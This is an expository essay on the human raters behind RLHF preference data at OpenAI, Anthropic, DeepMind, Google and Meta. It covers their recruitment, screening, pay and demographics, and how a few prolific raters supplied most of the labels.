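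The held-out raters came from the same two sources as the original raters, so they were probably also English-speaking online freelancers looking for similar work at similar pay. OpenAI published neither their number nor their demographics. Ouyang and colleagues called the experiment preliminary and wrote that they still needed to study broader groups of users and prompts on which people disagree.

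### "Who are we aligning to?"

In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model with the preferences of a set of raters, and that the raters' instructions, the fact that they were paid and the people who hired them had all influenced those preferences. This is unusually frank for a company's report on its own product. Researchers often describe this kind of training more broadly, as aligning a model with "human values".

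The InstructGPT paper also lists its researchers and OpenAI's customers as influences on the model. A customer building a product may not want what its users need, and might prefer a model that keeps people on its platform as long as possible. Raters could not see where an answer would be used, so they couldn't allow for this. OpenAI's customers also weren't typical of the people who use language models, let alone of those affected by them.

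Ouyang and colleagues set out to show that the method could align a model with one particular group for one particular purpose. They did not claim that raters, researchers or customers were the right people to decide how a model should behave. They also thought that nobody could train a single system to match everyone's preferences at once. They raised the option of building models that can take on the preferences of different groups, though such a model would still affect people outside the group that chose it.

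"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" lists among its limitations that the contractors were "clearly not representative" of everyone who would use the models or be affected by them, and that their beliefs, cultural backgrounds and personal histories might have affected their judgments. Most comparisons were labeled by only one contractor. The paper acknowledges that several labels per comparison could have shown where contractors disagreed and a single model was unlikely to suit them all.

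The InstructGPT paper also says that following the average rater may be wrong even when developers know that raters disagree. If a text mostly affects a minority group, for instance, developers might want to give more weight to raters from that group. They would then need to know which raters belong to which groups. OpenAI was not set up to do this, because it had asked its InstructGPT raters about ethnicity and nationality only in the anonymous survey and had said that it could not legally hire by demographic criteria.

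### OpenAI's next description of its raters

Later in 2022, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al.) described another OpenAI project in which contractors wrote summaries, pointed out flaws in the model's summaries and judged the criticisms the model wrote. The paper describes the raters as hourly contractors hired by OpenAI, all fluent in English and most of them native speakers.

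The InstructGPT survey did not cover native language, so this information is useful, but it is hard to connect the two pools. Four of the 18 people who gave a nationality in that survey were American or Canadian, and most of the others came from countries where few people grow up speaking English, so a pool made up mostly of native speakers seems like a different mix of people. OpenAI may have wanted stronger readers for a task that required reading long texts closely. Alternatively, many of the raters who did not answer the earlier survey may have been native speakers who worked on both projects.

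To check how well raters agreed, Saunders and colleagues generally gave 5% of the tasks to ten raters each, so the pool must have included at least ten people. They did not publish the pool's size, the raters' nationalities or the name of any vendor.

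## The American and British crowd workers of Anthropic and DeepMind, 2022

In April 2022, a month after the InstructGPT paper, the young company Anthropic described opening its rating tasks to hundreds of crowd workers in the United States. Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, two co-authors of the 2017 paper on preference training, now worked there. Anthropic used the workers' labels without checking whether they agreed with its researchers or each other, whereas OpenAI had picked about 40 people partly because they agreed with its researchers. Google also relied on crowd workers in the US that year, and its laboratory DeepMind relied on crowd workers in Britain.

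### Recruiting on Mechanical Turk

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic recruited workers mainly on Amazon Mechanical Turk, which OpenAI's researchers had avoided in 2020 because it gave them too little control. Workers had to live in the US and hold the "Masters" qualification, which Amazon gives to people with a good record on the site. The researchers also tried the site's wider, international workforce, but the data seemed considerably worse in spot-checks. They did not study the difference systematically.

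The researchers then read conversations by the most prolific workers and kept in touch with those who wrote in a sophisticated way about varied subjects. They banned a few whose work was very poor. They also hired freelancers on Upwork after similarly light vetting. The resulting group of around 30 "select" workers, about half from Mechanical Turk and half from Upwork, regularly received the high-priority tasks. Other Mechanical Turk workers did occasional tasks, mostly trying to provoke harmful answers.

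Anthropic aimed to pay everyone well above California's minimum wage. It paid Upwork freelancers by the hour, which made it easier to encourage careful work. It paid Mechanical Turk workers by the task, and they worked much faster and supplied about 80% of the data. The select workers talked to the researchers daily on Slack. When they pointed out that one version of the model was slow to reply, Anthropic raised the fee for tasks that used it.

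### Judging answers to their own questions

Workers on the helpfulness task asked the model for help with anything that could be done in text. At each turn they saw two answers, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. A conversation typically yielded about four comparisons. InstructGPT's raters mostly had to infer what a stranger wanted, but Anthropic's workers knew, because they had asked the question themselves. The drawback is that the questions reflected the workers' own interests, so nobody judged answers on subjects that none of them thought to raise.

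Anthropic discarded comparisons in which the worker chose the weakest preference on its scale, and gave all the others equal weight.

Bai and colleagues wanted to test a training method rather than define "helpful" or "harmless", so they mostly let workers interpret the words as they saw fit. They gave fuller instructions on honesty and manners. The model should help as a friend or an expert would, stay polite, and decline highly inappropriate requests. If a worker asked the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta, "$317" was a terrible answer because the model had no access to the actual price. In a great answer, the model said so and then guessed a few hundred dollars.

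The instructions also warned that the model often made up web addresses. Workers still often preferred answers with broken links, although the researchers described such links as probably one of the simplest lies to catch.

### Why Anthropic did not filter by agreement

OpenAI and Scale AI had checked raters against items that trusted people had already labelled. Bai and colleagues found this hard to do with open-ended conversations. They tried having workers review one another's choices, but agreement was a poor guide to quality. Workers who raised difficult subjects often got lower scores because it was harder to choose between two answers, so a worker who asked for advice about her parents would look less reliable than one who only asked for capital cities.

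Anthropic's researchers used crowd workers' writing as a proxy for their judgment, since they could assess it quickly by reading it. They conjectured that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also judge answers better. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give as good a return as a smaller, more thoroughly checked dataset.

Anthropic's researchers later measured agreement on about 320 comparisons and found that they and the workers chose the same answer about 63% of the time. Chance would give 50%, and OpenAI's trained summary raters had agreed with its researchers 77% of the time. Bai and colleagues called the 63% figure poor, but they suspected the sample was unrepresentative because the reward model was also several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

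The labels could still be useful even though raters agreed only 63% of the time. Two people who each pick the better answer 75% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, will agree on only 62.5% of comparisons. If three such people vote, the majority is right 84% of the time. A reward model can benefit in a similar way from many people's labels on similar comparisons.

There is some evidence that this happened. Anthropic's researchers had put together a separate set of test comparisons, and the largest reward model chose the answer they considered better 86% of the time. A Google team had reported an average of 75% for people taking the same test. The workers' ratings don't account for all of the model's performance, since it had first been trained on other preference data.

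Pooling labels cancels out mistakes only when people make different ones. If most workers are impressed by a confident answer with a dead link, the reward model will learn to score such answers highly. In its three most confident errors on the test, the model preferred a fuller, misleading answer to one that admitted ignorance. The worst involved a question about how US presidential elections work. The researchers preferred "I'm sorry but I don't know the answer" to an explanation that got the number of electoral votes wrong. They had written both answers, so the example may have been unlike anything in the training data, but the error is consistent with the workers' weakness for plausible detail.

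### Who the workers were

Bai and colleagues sent both groups an anonymous survey.

| Question | General workers (115 answers) | Select workers (28 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Female 52.2%, male 47.0%, non-binary 0.9% | Male 53.6%, female 46.4% |
| Ethnicity | White 81.7%, Black 8.7%, Asian 2.6%, Hispanic 0.9%, all others or not stated 6.1% | White 67.9%, Asian 10.7%, Black 3.6%, Hispanic 3.6%, other 14.3% |
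| Age | 18–24 0%, 25–34 25.2%, 35–44 33.9%, 45–54 23.5%, 55 or over 15.7%, not stated 1.7% | 18–24 7.1%, 25–34 39.3%, 35–44 42.9%, 45–54 10.7% |
| Education | High school or some college 34.8%, college degree 53.9%, graduate or professional degree 10.4%, other 0.9% | High school or some college 17.9%, college degree 57.1%, graduate or professional degree 14.3%, other or not stated 10.7% |
| Sexual orientation | Heterosexual 81.7%, bisexual 12.2%, gay or lesbian 4.3%, unsure or other 1.7% | Heterosexual 89.3%, gay or lesbian 7.1%, unsure 3.6% |

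The survey also covered disability, and about nine in ten people in each group reported none. It did not cover political views, religion, nationality or first language.

The select workers' column is more informative because these workers received the high-priority tasks and the 28 answers cover nearly all of a group of around 30, whereas about half of OpenAI's InstructGPT raters answered its survey. The select workers were younger than the general workers and less likely to be white, but with 28 people the difference in ethnicity could easily be due to chance. Both groups were older than the InstructGPT respondents. Of the select workers, 13 of 28 were under 35, compared with 29 of 115 general workers and 14 of 19 InstructGPT respondents.

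### The published comparisons

The dataset contained about 162,000 comparisons, 118,000 for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness, and Anthropic published it for others to use. Chalkidis treats the paper describing the dataset and another from the same year as the main documentation for the first model of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, because no other documentation exists. This doesn't establish that Claude learned from these labels, but no other raters for the model are better documented.

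Each published comparison consists of two versions of a conversation, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. It doesn't include a worker number, whether the label came from Mechanical Turk or Upwork, whether the worker was a select or a general one, or how strong the preference was. Researchers can study the conversations, as *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) does in an audit of the dataset, but they can't tell whether two labels came from the same person.

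This also complicates Siththaranjan and colleagues' comparison of the two halves of the dataset. The halves differed in their instructions and conversations, and probably also in who rated them, since Anthropic gave the general workers mostly harmlessness tasks. Nobody outside the company can separate the effects of these differences.

### The red team

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the harmlessness work more fully. A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic's had 324 US-based workers, 307 from Mechanical Turk and 17 from Upwork, and worked between November 2021 and June 2022.

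The task was to get the model to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". Workers chose their own subjects, and Anthropic encouraged them to stick to ones they were comfortable reading about. At each turn a worker saw two answers and picked the more harmful one, and Anthropic trained the reward model to score the less harmful one higher. At the end of the conversation the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations and could finish at least two sets an hour, so they could earn at least $15 an hour. Upwork freelancers earned at least $20 an hour.

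Anthropic did not define "harmful", and people disagreed about it. Three other workers reviewed each of 1,000 conversations and rated the attack's success on the same scale the attacker had used. Agreement among the attacker and the three reviewers was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. Reducing the scale to success or failure raised it to 0.49, and leaving out the attacker raised it to 0.55. The attackers evidently judged their own work a little differently from the reviewers. The reward model learned from the attackers' choices between answers, not from these ratings, but those choices depended on the same personal sense of what counts as harmful.

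Some workers also saved effort by using a template, asking for an insulting term for one group after another. This paid as much as a thoughtful attack. Others asked how to make a bomb or methamphetamine. Ganguli and colleagues did not know whether these workers had the expertise to tell which of two answers was more dangerous.

The demographic survey used US census categories and let people decline any question. The published table covers 115 of the 324 workers, and its figures match those for the general workers in Anthropic's earlier paper, so both papers evidently used the same survey. In the main text, however, Ganguli and colleagues report that 79% of workers were white and 66% had a degree. Those percentages match the general and select workers combined, a group of 143 people of whom 113 were white and 94 had a degree.

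Anthropic compared these figures with the US population, which was 75.8% white, and concluded that white people were slightly over-represented. This understates the gap, because the census figure includes Hispanic people who identify as white, while Anthropic's survey listed "Hispanic, Latino, or Spanish" as a separate answer and each person seems to have chosen one. Non-Hispanic white people made up about 59% of the population. Nearly a fifth of Americans are Hispanic, but only two of the 143 workers chose that answer. College graduates were more over-represented than white people by either measure, since only 32.9% of the population had a college degree.

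Because the survey was anonymous, Ganguli and colleagues could not examine whether workers' backgrounds affected the attacks they tried. But they published more about individual workers than the earlier release had. Each of the 38,961 attacks carries an anonymous worker number and a marker for whether the worker came from Upwork, so anyone can see that a small minority of the workers wrote most of the attacks. Someone might recover worker numbers for many of the harmlessness comparisons by matching the text of the conversations, but this would not reveal the workers' identities or backgrounds.

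Ganguli and colleagues were unsure who should do this work. Their list of open questions for other researchers begins with "Who should red team and why?"

### DeepMind's rules

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained Sparrow, a chatbot that can support its answers with results from Google Search. Because "harmful" is vague, they broke it up into 23 short rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice" and "Do not make statements which are threatening". A rater received one rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and then judged whether it had.

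A rule lets a rater judge only whether a chatbot gave financial advice, for example, without having to decide whether it should. The people who write the rules decide that. DeepMind's researchers drew on published work about the risks of language models and consulted an in-house lawyer on legal, financial and medical advice.

Glaese and colleagues found that raters disagreed about whether Sparrow had broken a rule. Some requirements were ambiguous, and raters often lacked the knowledge to tell whether the evidence supported a claim.

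In a second task, the British raters chose the best of several ways to continue a conversation. The model wrote both sides, so the raters also chose what the imaginary user would say next, but only from options the model had produced.

Raters first completed an interactive tutorial. To improve the data, the researchers also used comprehension checks, which tested whether raters understood the task, not whether they shared the researchers' taste. An independent ethics committee reviewed the study, including the pay, and DeepMind's policy required at least a living wage for the place where each rater lived. Raters could skip upsetting rules without penalty. The researchers published a summary of the raters' broad demographics and the results of a survey on their well-being in an appendix.

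### Google's majority votes

Google's chatbot LaMDA came earlier, in January 2022, and its raters judged each answer separately instead of comparing answers. In *LaMDA* (2022), Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues asked crowd workers to mark each answer "yes", "no" or "maybe" for whether it was sensible, specific and interesting, and whether it violated any of a list of safety objectives based on Google's published AI principles. They trained LaMDA to predict these marks, then used its predictions to discard unsafe answers and rank the rest. This isn't RLHF, since it involves no reinforcement learning, but the raters' judgments still determined which answers users saw.

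Google sought a demographically diverse set of workers for its safety data. The published demographic information covers 106 volunteers, 20 crowd workers and 116 safety raters from a US crowd-worker pool. All the raters' conversations were in English. To collect the safety data, Google asked some workers to chat naturally with the model, bring up sensitive topics, or try to make it break its safety objectives, and asked others to judge the answers.

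Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Google routinely paid for several opinions on the same answer. Five people judged its quality and three judged its safety, and the majority decided. This protects against a careless rater, but it also removes much of the benefit of recruiting a diverse group. If 30% of the pool considers an answer insulting to their religion, there is still a 78% chance that at least two of three randomly chosen raters will judge it safe.

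Google trained on the raters' majority vote, so the model learned the same thing from a 2–1 split as from a unanimous vote. If Google had trained on each rater's mark separately, as Anthropic did with its single labels, a dissenting rater's objection would at least have lowered the score.

### Screening raters or trusting a crowd

When OpenAI screened applicants for InstructGPT, it treated disagreement with its researchers largely as a fault in the applicant. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic treated disagreement partly as a result of asking interesting questions, and expected the rest to average out. Screening can catch careless people and a crowd can dilute one person's oddities, but screening can't catch a bias that the researchers share, and averaging can't remove a habit that most of the crowd has in common.

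Neither company trained the same model with both kinds of pool, so there is no direct test of which works better. OpenAI's results offer some support for Anthropic's approach. Filtering labels by agreement had not improved OpenAI's 2020 reward model, and InstructGPT's unscreened raters agreed with one another at least as often as the screened ones.

Anthropic's crowd was less varied than the word "crowd" suggests. Bai and colleagues called their data diverse but did not claim that the workers represented any population. They also screened workers by country and by how well they wrote to a chatbot. A freelancer in Manila could work on InstructGPT but not on Anthropic's main tasks. The 18 people who gave OpenAI a nationality came from ten countries, so OpenAI's smaller, more closely screened pool was more varied in nationality than Anthropic's.

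| Pool | Where raters lived | How the developer chose or prepared them | What they judged | Whose judgment counted | Published demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Mostly the US and Southeast Asia, according to OpenAI | Tests of agreement with researchers and of tactful writing | Ranking of 4 to 9 answers | Usually one rater | 19 of about 40 people |
| Anthropic, select workers | US | Spot-checks of their conversations | The more helpful or more harmful of two answers | The worker in the conversation | 28 of around 30 people |
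| Anthropic, red team | US | Mostly through Amazon's "Masters" qualification | The more harmful of two answers | The worker in the conversation | 115 of 324 people |
| Sparrow | UK | Tutorial and comprehension checks | Whether the model broke a given rule, and the best of several replies | For rules, the rater who tried to break them | Broad summary in an appendix |
| LaMDA | US | Demographic diversity, for safety ratings | Quality and safety, marked "yes", "no" or "maybe" | The majority of three or five raters | 106 volunteers, 20 crowd workers and 116 safety raters |

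## How a few prolific raters supply most of the labels

Nakano and colleagues report that five of WebGPT's 56 contractors provided about half the data. If the hours were split the same way, each of those five worked about 510 hours, or nearly 13 full-time weeks, and each of the other 51 worked about 50 hours.

Anthropic's data was similarly lopsided. According to Bai and colleagues, roughly 20 crowd workers accounted for about 80% of it. If that share held for all 162,000 comparisons, those 20 made about 6,500 each on average. It may not have, because the researchers seem to have counted while they were choosing their select workers, and the pool kept changing. Ganguli and colleagues found that about 50 workers on the red team wrote about 80% of the attacks, an average of about 620 each, compared with fewer than 30 each for the others.

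### The effective number of raters

Label concentration is the degree to which a few raters supply most of the labels. One way to measure it is to ask how many equally active raters would be equivalent to the actual pool:

effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

Here p₁ is the share of labels from the first rater, p₂ the share from the second, and so on. If 56 people each supply 1/56 of the labels, the formula gives 56. If one person supplies nearly all of them, the result is close to 1.

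For WebGPT, suppose the top five contractors supplied 10% of the labels each. Their squared shares add up to 5 × 0.01, or 0.05. If the other 51 split the remaining half evenly, they supplied 0.98% each, and their squared shares add another 0.0049. The effective number of contractors is then 1/0.0549, or about 18.

The true figure is probably lower, because an uneven split always increases the sum of squares. If one of the five had supplied 30% of the data and the other four 5% each, the effective number would be below 10. The shares Nakano and colleagues report combine demonstrations and comparisons, so the figure for preference labels alone could be higher or lower.

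The same calculation gives at most 31 effective raters for Anthropic's main data, however many other people contributed, and at most 77 for the red team's attacks.

The smaller the effective number of raters, the more a pool's labels depend on which raters happen to be in it. Suppose half of all possible raters always side with the would-be baker and half with the parents. The share of labels favoring the baker will vary from pool to pool, with a standard deviation of 0.5 divided by the square root of the effective number. That is about 7 percentage points for 56 equally active raters and 12 for an effective number of 18.

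A few prolific raters can also override the majority of a pool. Suppose WebGPT's five prolific contractors all sided with the parents and the other 51, or 91% of the pool, sided with the baker. If each contractor gave one label, the reward model would learn a gap of log(51/5), or 2.3, in the baker's favor. But the five supplied half the labels, so the gap would be zero. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that the reward model in effect counts each label as a vote, so a rater who gives thousands of labels gets thousands of votes.

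Theorists sometimes ignore this imbalance. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), which studies how to combine raters' preferences, assumes that each comparison goes to a rater drawn uniformly at random. In a large dataset, this would give raters similar shares of the labels, but the shares at OpenAI and Anthropic were uneven.

Developers can spread the work more evenly. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) describes Community Alignment, a Meta dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid raters. The median rater had 26 conversations and made 67 comparisons. The average was about 65 comparisons, so there is no sign that a few people did most of the work, which would normally pull the average well above the median. A few raters could still have been very prolific if many others did very little.

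### What happens when a model meets new people

The best-known evidence that concentration matters comes from datasets in which crowd workers wrote text. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) trained BERT, a language model from Google, on each of three datasets that researchers use to train and test language understanding. For MNLI, workers read a sentence and wrote another that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. For OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, they wrote multiple-choice questions.

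| | MNLI | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 402,517 | 5,457 | 11,096 |
| Workers | 380 | 84 | 132 |
| Share written by the top five workers | 22% | 53% | 70% |
| Effective number of workers (calculated, at most) | 67 | 12 | 10 |
| Accuracy without and with the worker's identifier | 82.9%, 84.5% | 52.2%, 56.4% | 53.6%, 55.3% |
| Change in accuracy on unseen workers, in points | −4.6 to +2.5 | −23.3 to −12.4 | −9.5 to +6.5 |

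Geva and colleagues first added to each example the ID of the worker who wrote it. BERT's accuracy rose on all three datasets, although the gain on CommonsenseQA could easily be due to chance. Knowing who wrote a science question shouldn't help answer it, so BERT was presumably using the workers' habits. For example, a worker might tend to make the right answer the longest.

BERT could also often identify prolific workers from their writing alone. Its F1 score (1 is perfect) was between 0.76 and 0.91 for CommonsenseQA's top five workers and 0.8 for the person who wrote 24% of OpenBookQA. On MNLI it was below 0.5.

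The researchers then removed five less active workers from the training data, tested BERT on only those workers' examples, and compared its accuracy with that on a random test set of the same size. They repeated this with five groups per dataset. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell by 12 to 23 points for every group. Results on the other two datasets were mixed. Some test sets were tiny, with about 44 questions in the smallest OpenBookQA group.

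Geva and colleagues tested whether the removed workers had simply written harder questions. They held out each of the top five workers in turn, then moved 10% to 30% of that person's examples back into the training data, keeping its size constant. Accuracy on the rest of that person's examples rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA but barely changed on MNLI. A small sample of someone's work shouldn't help so much if the questions were just hard. They suggest that MNLI held up better because its work was less concentrated among a few people and because it was much bigger, but three datasets are too few to separate the two explanations.

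### Does this apply to preference labels?

Raters who only compare answers are harder to identify from the data than people who write questions. Most of WebGPT's questions came from Reddit and its models wrote the answers, so the data gave a reward model little information about who the rater was. Anthropic's workers wrote the prompts as well as judging the answers. Its reward model could in principle learn that people who write in a certain way like long answers, and then predict other people's preferences less accurately. Geva and colleagues' results make this plausible, but they did not test reward models.

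OpenAI's test on InstructGPT is a closer match. When Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model without a fifth of the raters, its accuracy was 2.8 percentage points lower on those raters than on the ones it had learned from, a much smaller drop than on OpenBookQA. But OpenAI had screened the raters for agreement with its researchers, and it did not vary how evenly the labels were spread among them. A direct test would train one reward model on labels from a few people and another on the same number of labels from many, then compare their accuracy on raters left out of both.

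Bai and colleagues at Anthropic split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then tuned a chatbot to score well on the first reward model and also scored it with the second. The two scores stayed close for about the first 150,000 training samples and then diverged. This check can expose a chatbot that exploits the flaws of one reward model. But Bai and colleagues describe splitting the data, not the workers, so the same 20 people probably supplied most of both halves, and any taste they shared would have raised both scores.

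Ganguli and colleagues checked whether prolific workers had skewed their red team results. They reanalyzed the attacks with a statistical model that accounted for each worker's skill at provoking harmful answers, and their main findings about which chatbots were hardest to attack held. The check doesn't show whether the reward model had learned the prolific workers' ideas of harm.

### The case for a small core

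Relying on a few people has practical advantages, especially when the task is hard to learn. The 100 or so comparisons that OpenAI used to check each WebGPT rater took about 17 hours at the average pace. For someone who worked 50 hours in total, that was a third of their time, but for one of the five prolific contractors it was about 3%.

A small core of raters is also easier to supervise. Anthropic's researchers could check the source of most of their data by reading conversations from about 20 people, and a developer can explain a change in the guidelines to that many people in a chat room. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that companies can monitor hired raters to make sure they work carefully, which is harder with ordinary users.

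Experience may have drawbacks, however. Anthropic discouraged its workers from repeating themselves, and Bai and colleagues suspected that people who had done the task many times drifted towards more esoteric conversations. Such conversations add variety but may be less like what ordinary users ask.

The way developers pay raters also affects who becomes prolific. Hourly pay, which WebGPT used, mainly favors people who work longer. Pay per task, which most of Anthropic's red team received, favors speed and shortcuts such as template attacks. A fast worker's choices then have more influence, whether or not she has better judgment.

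Demographic tables are also less informative when a few raters supply most of the labels. Anthropic's figures on its general workers' ages and ethnicities could look quite different if each worker were weighted by the number of labels they supplied.

Whether a small core of raters is a good idea depends mostly on the task. Five well-trained people may be enough to judge whether a web page supports a claim. But they are too few to decide how much say parents should have in their children's careers, because training can't give five people the range of views found among millions of users.

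### Missing rater identifiers

A developer can reduce the influence of prolific raters by capping the number of labels each person supplies, or by giving their labels less weight. Both methods require a rater identifier, a code that shows which labels came from the same person. Outsiders also need these identifiers to measure how concentrated the labels are among raters, or to test a reward model on raters whose labels were not used to train it.

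Public datasets often don't show which rater gave each label. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes a way to audit labels for the effects of stress on raters. It notes that available datasets typically contain the prompt, the answers and the label, often with a timestamp, but that rater identifiers "may be available, but not reliably". An auditor needs those identifiers to check whether a rater's choices drift during a session. Otherwise, the auditor can only look for changes across the whole dataset, by date or topic.

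Anthropic's main dataset shows how missing data on comparisons per rater can lead to mistakes. Zhang and colleagues list the median number of comparisons per rater as "Unknown" and the number of raters as 115. But the 115 are the general workers who answered Anthropic's survey, and the red team alone had 324 members. Dividing the comparisons by 115 would give about 1,500 per person, which doesn't describe the 20 prolific workers or any other group of raters.

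Anthropic published worker IDs for its red team's conversations, so anyone can calculate the effective number of workers almost exactly. Small discrepancies remain, such as 319 possible IDs for 324 workers. Ganguli and colleagues state that nobody can identify individuals from the data.

Developers sometimes merge several people's judgments before training. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) averaged the three most similar ratings of each pair of answers and rounded the result. This protects against careless ratings, but the final label doesn't show who agreed with whom, and a rater who often dissents may have little influence on it.

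Identifiers can also help developers judge how careful raters are. *Users as Annotators* proposes showing people answers from a stronger and a weaker model. Attentive people should choose the stronger model's answer more often, while careless ones may choose at random, so a person's record suggests how closely they read. However, someone who sincerely prefers the weaker model's style may look careless.

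Even a complete set of identifiers would not show how independent the raters are. The effective number above treats every rater as independent, but people who work for the same vendor under the same conditions may make similar choices. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate this with a formula from survey statistics, using 1,000 imaginary raters in groups of 200, with one label each and a correlation of 0.1 between judgments within a group. The formula divides 1,000 by 1 + 199 × 0.1, or 20.9, giving the equivalent of about 48 independent raters. The 0.1 is illustrative, and they note that nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF raters.

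## Llama 2 and its undescribed raters, 2023

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, a family of language models that outside developers could download and build on. Meta collected more than 1.4 million preference labels to train the chatbot version. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), the accompanying paper, describes the rating task and the tests for applicants in some detail but gives almost no information about the people who passed them.

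### The task

As at Anthropic, raters judged answers to prompts they had written. Each rater read two answers from different versions of the model, picked the better one and marked it as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure".

Meta collected labels for helpfulness and safety separately, with different guidelines. On safety tasks, raters wrote prompts meant to provoke an unsafe answer, then chose the safer response. The safety guidelines listed risks such as crime, hateful content and unqualified medical or financial advice, along with ways to trick the model, including false premises and role play.

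Raters also recorded which answers were safe. Both answers were safe in 47% of the safety comparisons, neither was in 35%, and only the preferred one was in 18%. Meta left out any comparison in which the rater preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because the researchers believed that people would prefer safer answers. So if a rater preferred a risky but useful answer to a safe, evasive one, that label did not affect the reward model.

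OpenAI and Anthropic had ignored how strongly raters preferred an answer. Meta added a margin, m, to the usual loss:

loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) − m )

In one version, the margin m was 1 for "significantly better", 2/3 for "better", 1/3 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". Suppose the reward model scores answer A to the would-be baker 0.8 points above answer B. If a rater finds A negligibly better, the loss is 0.37 and training widens the gap with a push of 0.31, as before. If she finds it significantly better, the loss is 0.80 and the push is 0.55. Raters who tend to use the stronger words therefore have more influence, whether or not they judge better. The margin raised the helpfulness model's average accuracy only from 62.5% to 63.0%.

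### Fourteen weekly batches

Meta collected the comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last as Meta took on more raters and they got used to the task. The total was 1,418,091, more than eight times the size of Anthropic's published dataset, and over half came in the last four batches.

Meta collected the raters' labels over time because a reward model becomes less accurate when the chatbot starts producing answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. Meta therefore needed fresh labels for the answers of each new version of the chatbot. Raters also began with fairly simple prompts and moved on to harder ones.

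As the chatbot improved, the two answers raters compared became harder to tell apart. In later batches, raters chose "negligibly better/unsure" much more often and "significantly better" much less often. The helpfulness reward model predicted 81% of the "significantly better" choices in a test set but only 55% of the "negligibly better" ones, barely above chance. Touvron and colleagues attribute the difficulty partly to raters' subjectivity. A rater's background and taste probably matter most in close comparisons, and most of the labels come from the weeks when these were most common.

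Meta's final tests against rival chatbots also suggest that helpfulness is more a matter of taste than safety is. Three raters judged each item, and Meta measured their agreement with Gwet's AC2, a statistic that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Agreement was between 0.37 and 0.55 for helpfulness, but averaged 0.92 for the safety of Llama 2's answers. Agreement on safety was lower for chatbots that often gave unsafe answers, so the high figure partly reflects how many of Llama 2's answers were plainly harmless.

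### Labels from other companies' raters

Llama 2 learned from other companies' raters as well as Meta's own. The researchers started with public datasets while waiting for their own labels, and kept them because they did no apparent harm. The safety reward model learned from all of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, so the American crowd workers who had tried to provoke Anthropic's model in 2022 also influenced what Meta's model treated as harmful. The public data also included comparisons by OpenAI's summary raters and WebGPT contractors, so the best-documented raters behind Llama 2 had worked for Meta's competitors.

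### The selection test

Applicants took four tests.

| Test | What applicants did | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three timed sections on grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, 50 minutes in total | 90% on the first section to continue, then an average score of 4 on the other two |
| 2 | 42 questions on sensitive topics and ranking answers, including two written answers | Agreement with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers, and 4 out of 5 for the writing |
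| 3 | 31 questions that involved grading and ranking answers | Agreement with Meta's team on more than 26 |
| 4 | Written replies to at least 6 of 18 prompts | An average score above 4 |

Meta's tests resembled OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT, but the pass marks were higher. The third test required 27 matching answers out of 31, or 87%, compared with about 75% at OpenAI. An applicant with a 75% chance of agreeing with Meta's team on each question would pass the third test only about one time in twelve. Meta's questions may have been easier, however, and Touvron and colleagues did not publish how many applicants passed.

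The raters who passed the tests could have come from many countries, but they needed good English, and few could have disagreed with Meta's staff about sensitive topics.

It is unclear whether every rater took all four tests. Chalkidis interprets them as applying to the people who wrote demonstrations, and concludes that we do not know whether they applied to those who compared answers. Two of the tests focused on writing, and the fourth assessed whether applicants' replies were ready for production.

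The paper's wording suggests a broader scope, however. The appendix on raters begins by mentioning both demonstrations and preferences, and the passage on selection refers to "our different data collection tasks". The second and third tests included ranking answers, an odd thing to test if applicants were only going to write. Most likely, the tests covered both the raters who wrote demonstrations and those who gave preferences, although Meta may not have put everyone through all four when it was adding raters every week.

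Another check seems to have applied only to demonstrations. Content managers read them, fixed small mistakes and rejected those that needed major changes. Their criteria, such as correct grammar and consistency with the earlier conversation, make sense for written answers but not for a choice between two.

### What Meta left out

Touvron and colleagues published neither the number of raters nor any demographics, as Chalkidis also found. They described how they chose raters and collected the labels, but not the raters' countries, first languages or pay. They thanked their raters as a group and named 15 internal leads who organized the work, whereas OpenAI had thanked 39 InstructGPT raters by name.

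The last batch, of 249,356 comparisons, gives a rough idea of how many people Meta needed. If each comparison took three minutes, the batch would have taken about 12,500 hours, or a week's full-time work for some 310 people. At ten minutes each, the average for WebGPT, Meta would have needed over 1,000 people. The true number could be higher if many worked part-time.

The paper gives a headcount only for its red team, which had over 350 members, including Meta employees, contract workers and people from outside vendors. Some were experts in fields such as cybersecurity, election fraud and civil rights. Touvron and colleagues wrote that the team also included people from a variety of socioeconomic, gender, ethnic and racial groups, but gave no breakdown. Meta used data from the red team's work in later training, so some of its members also influenced the model, but they were not the main rater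 pool.

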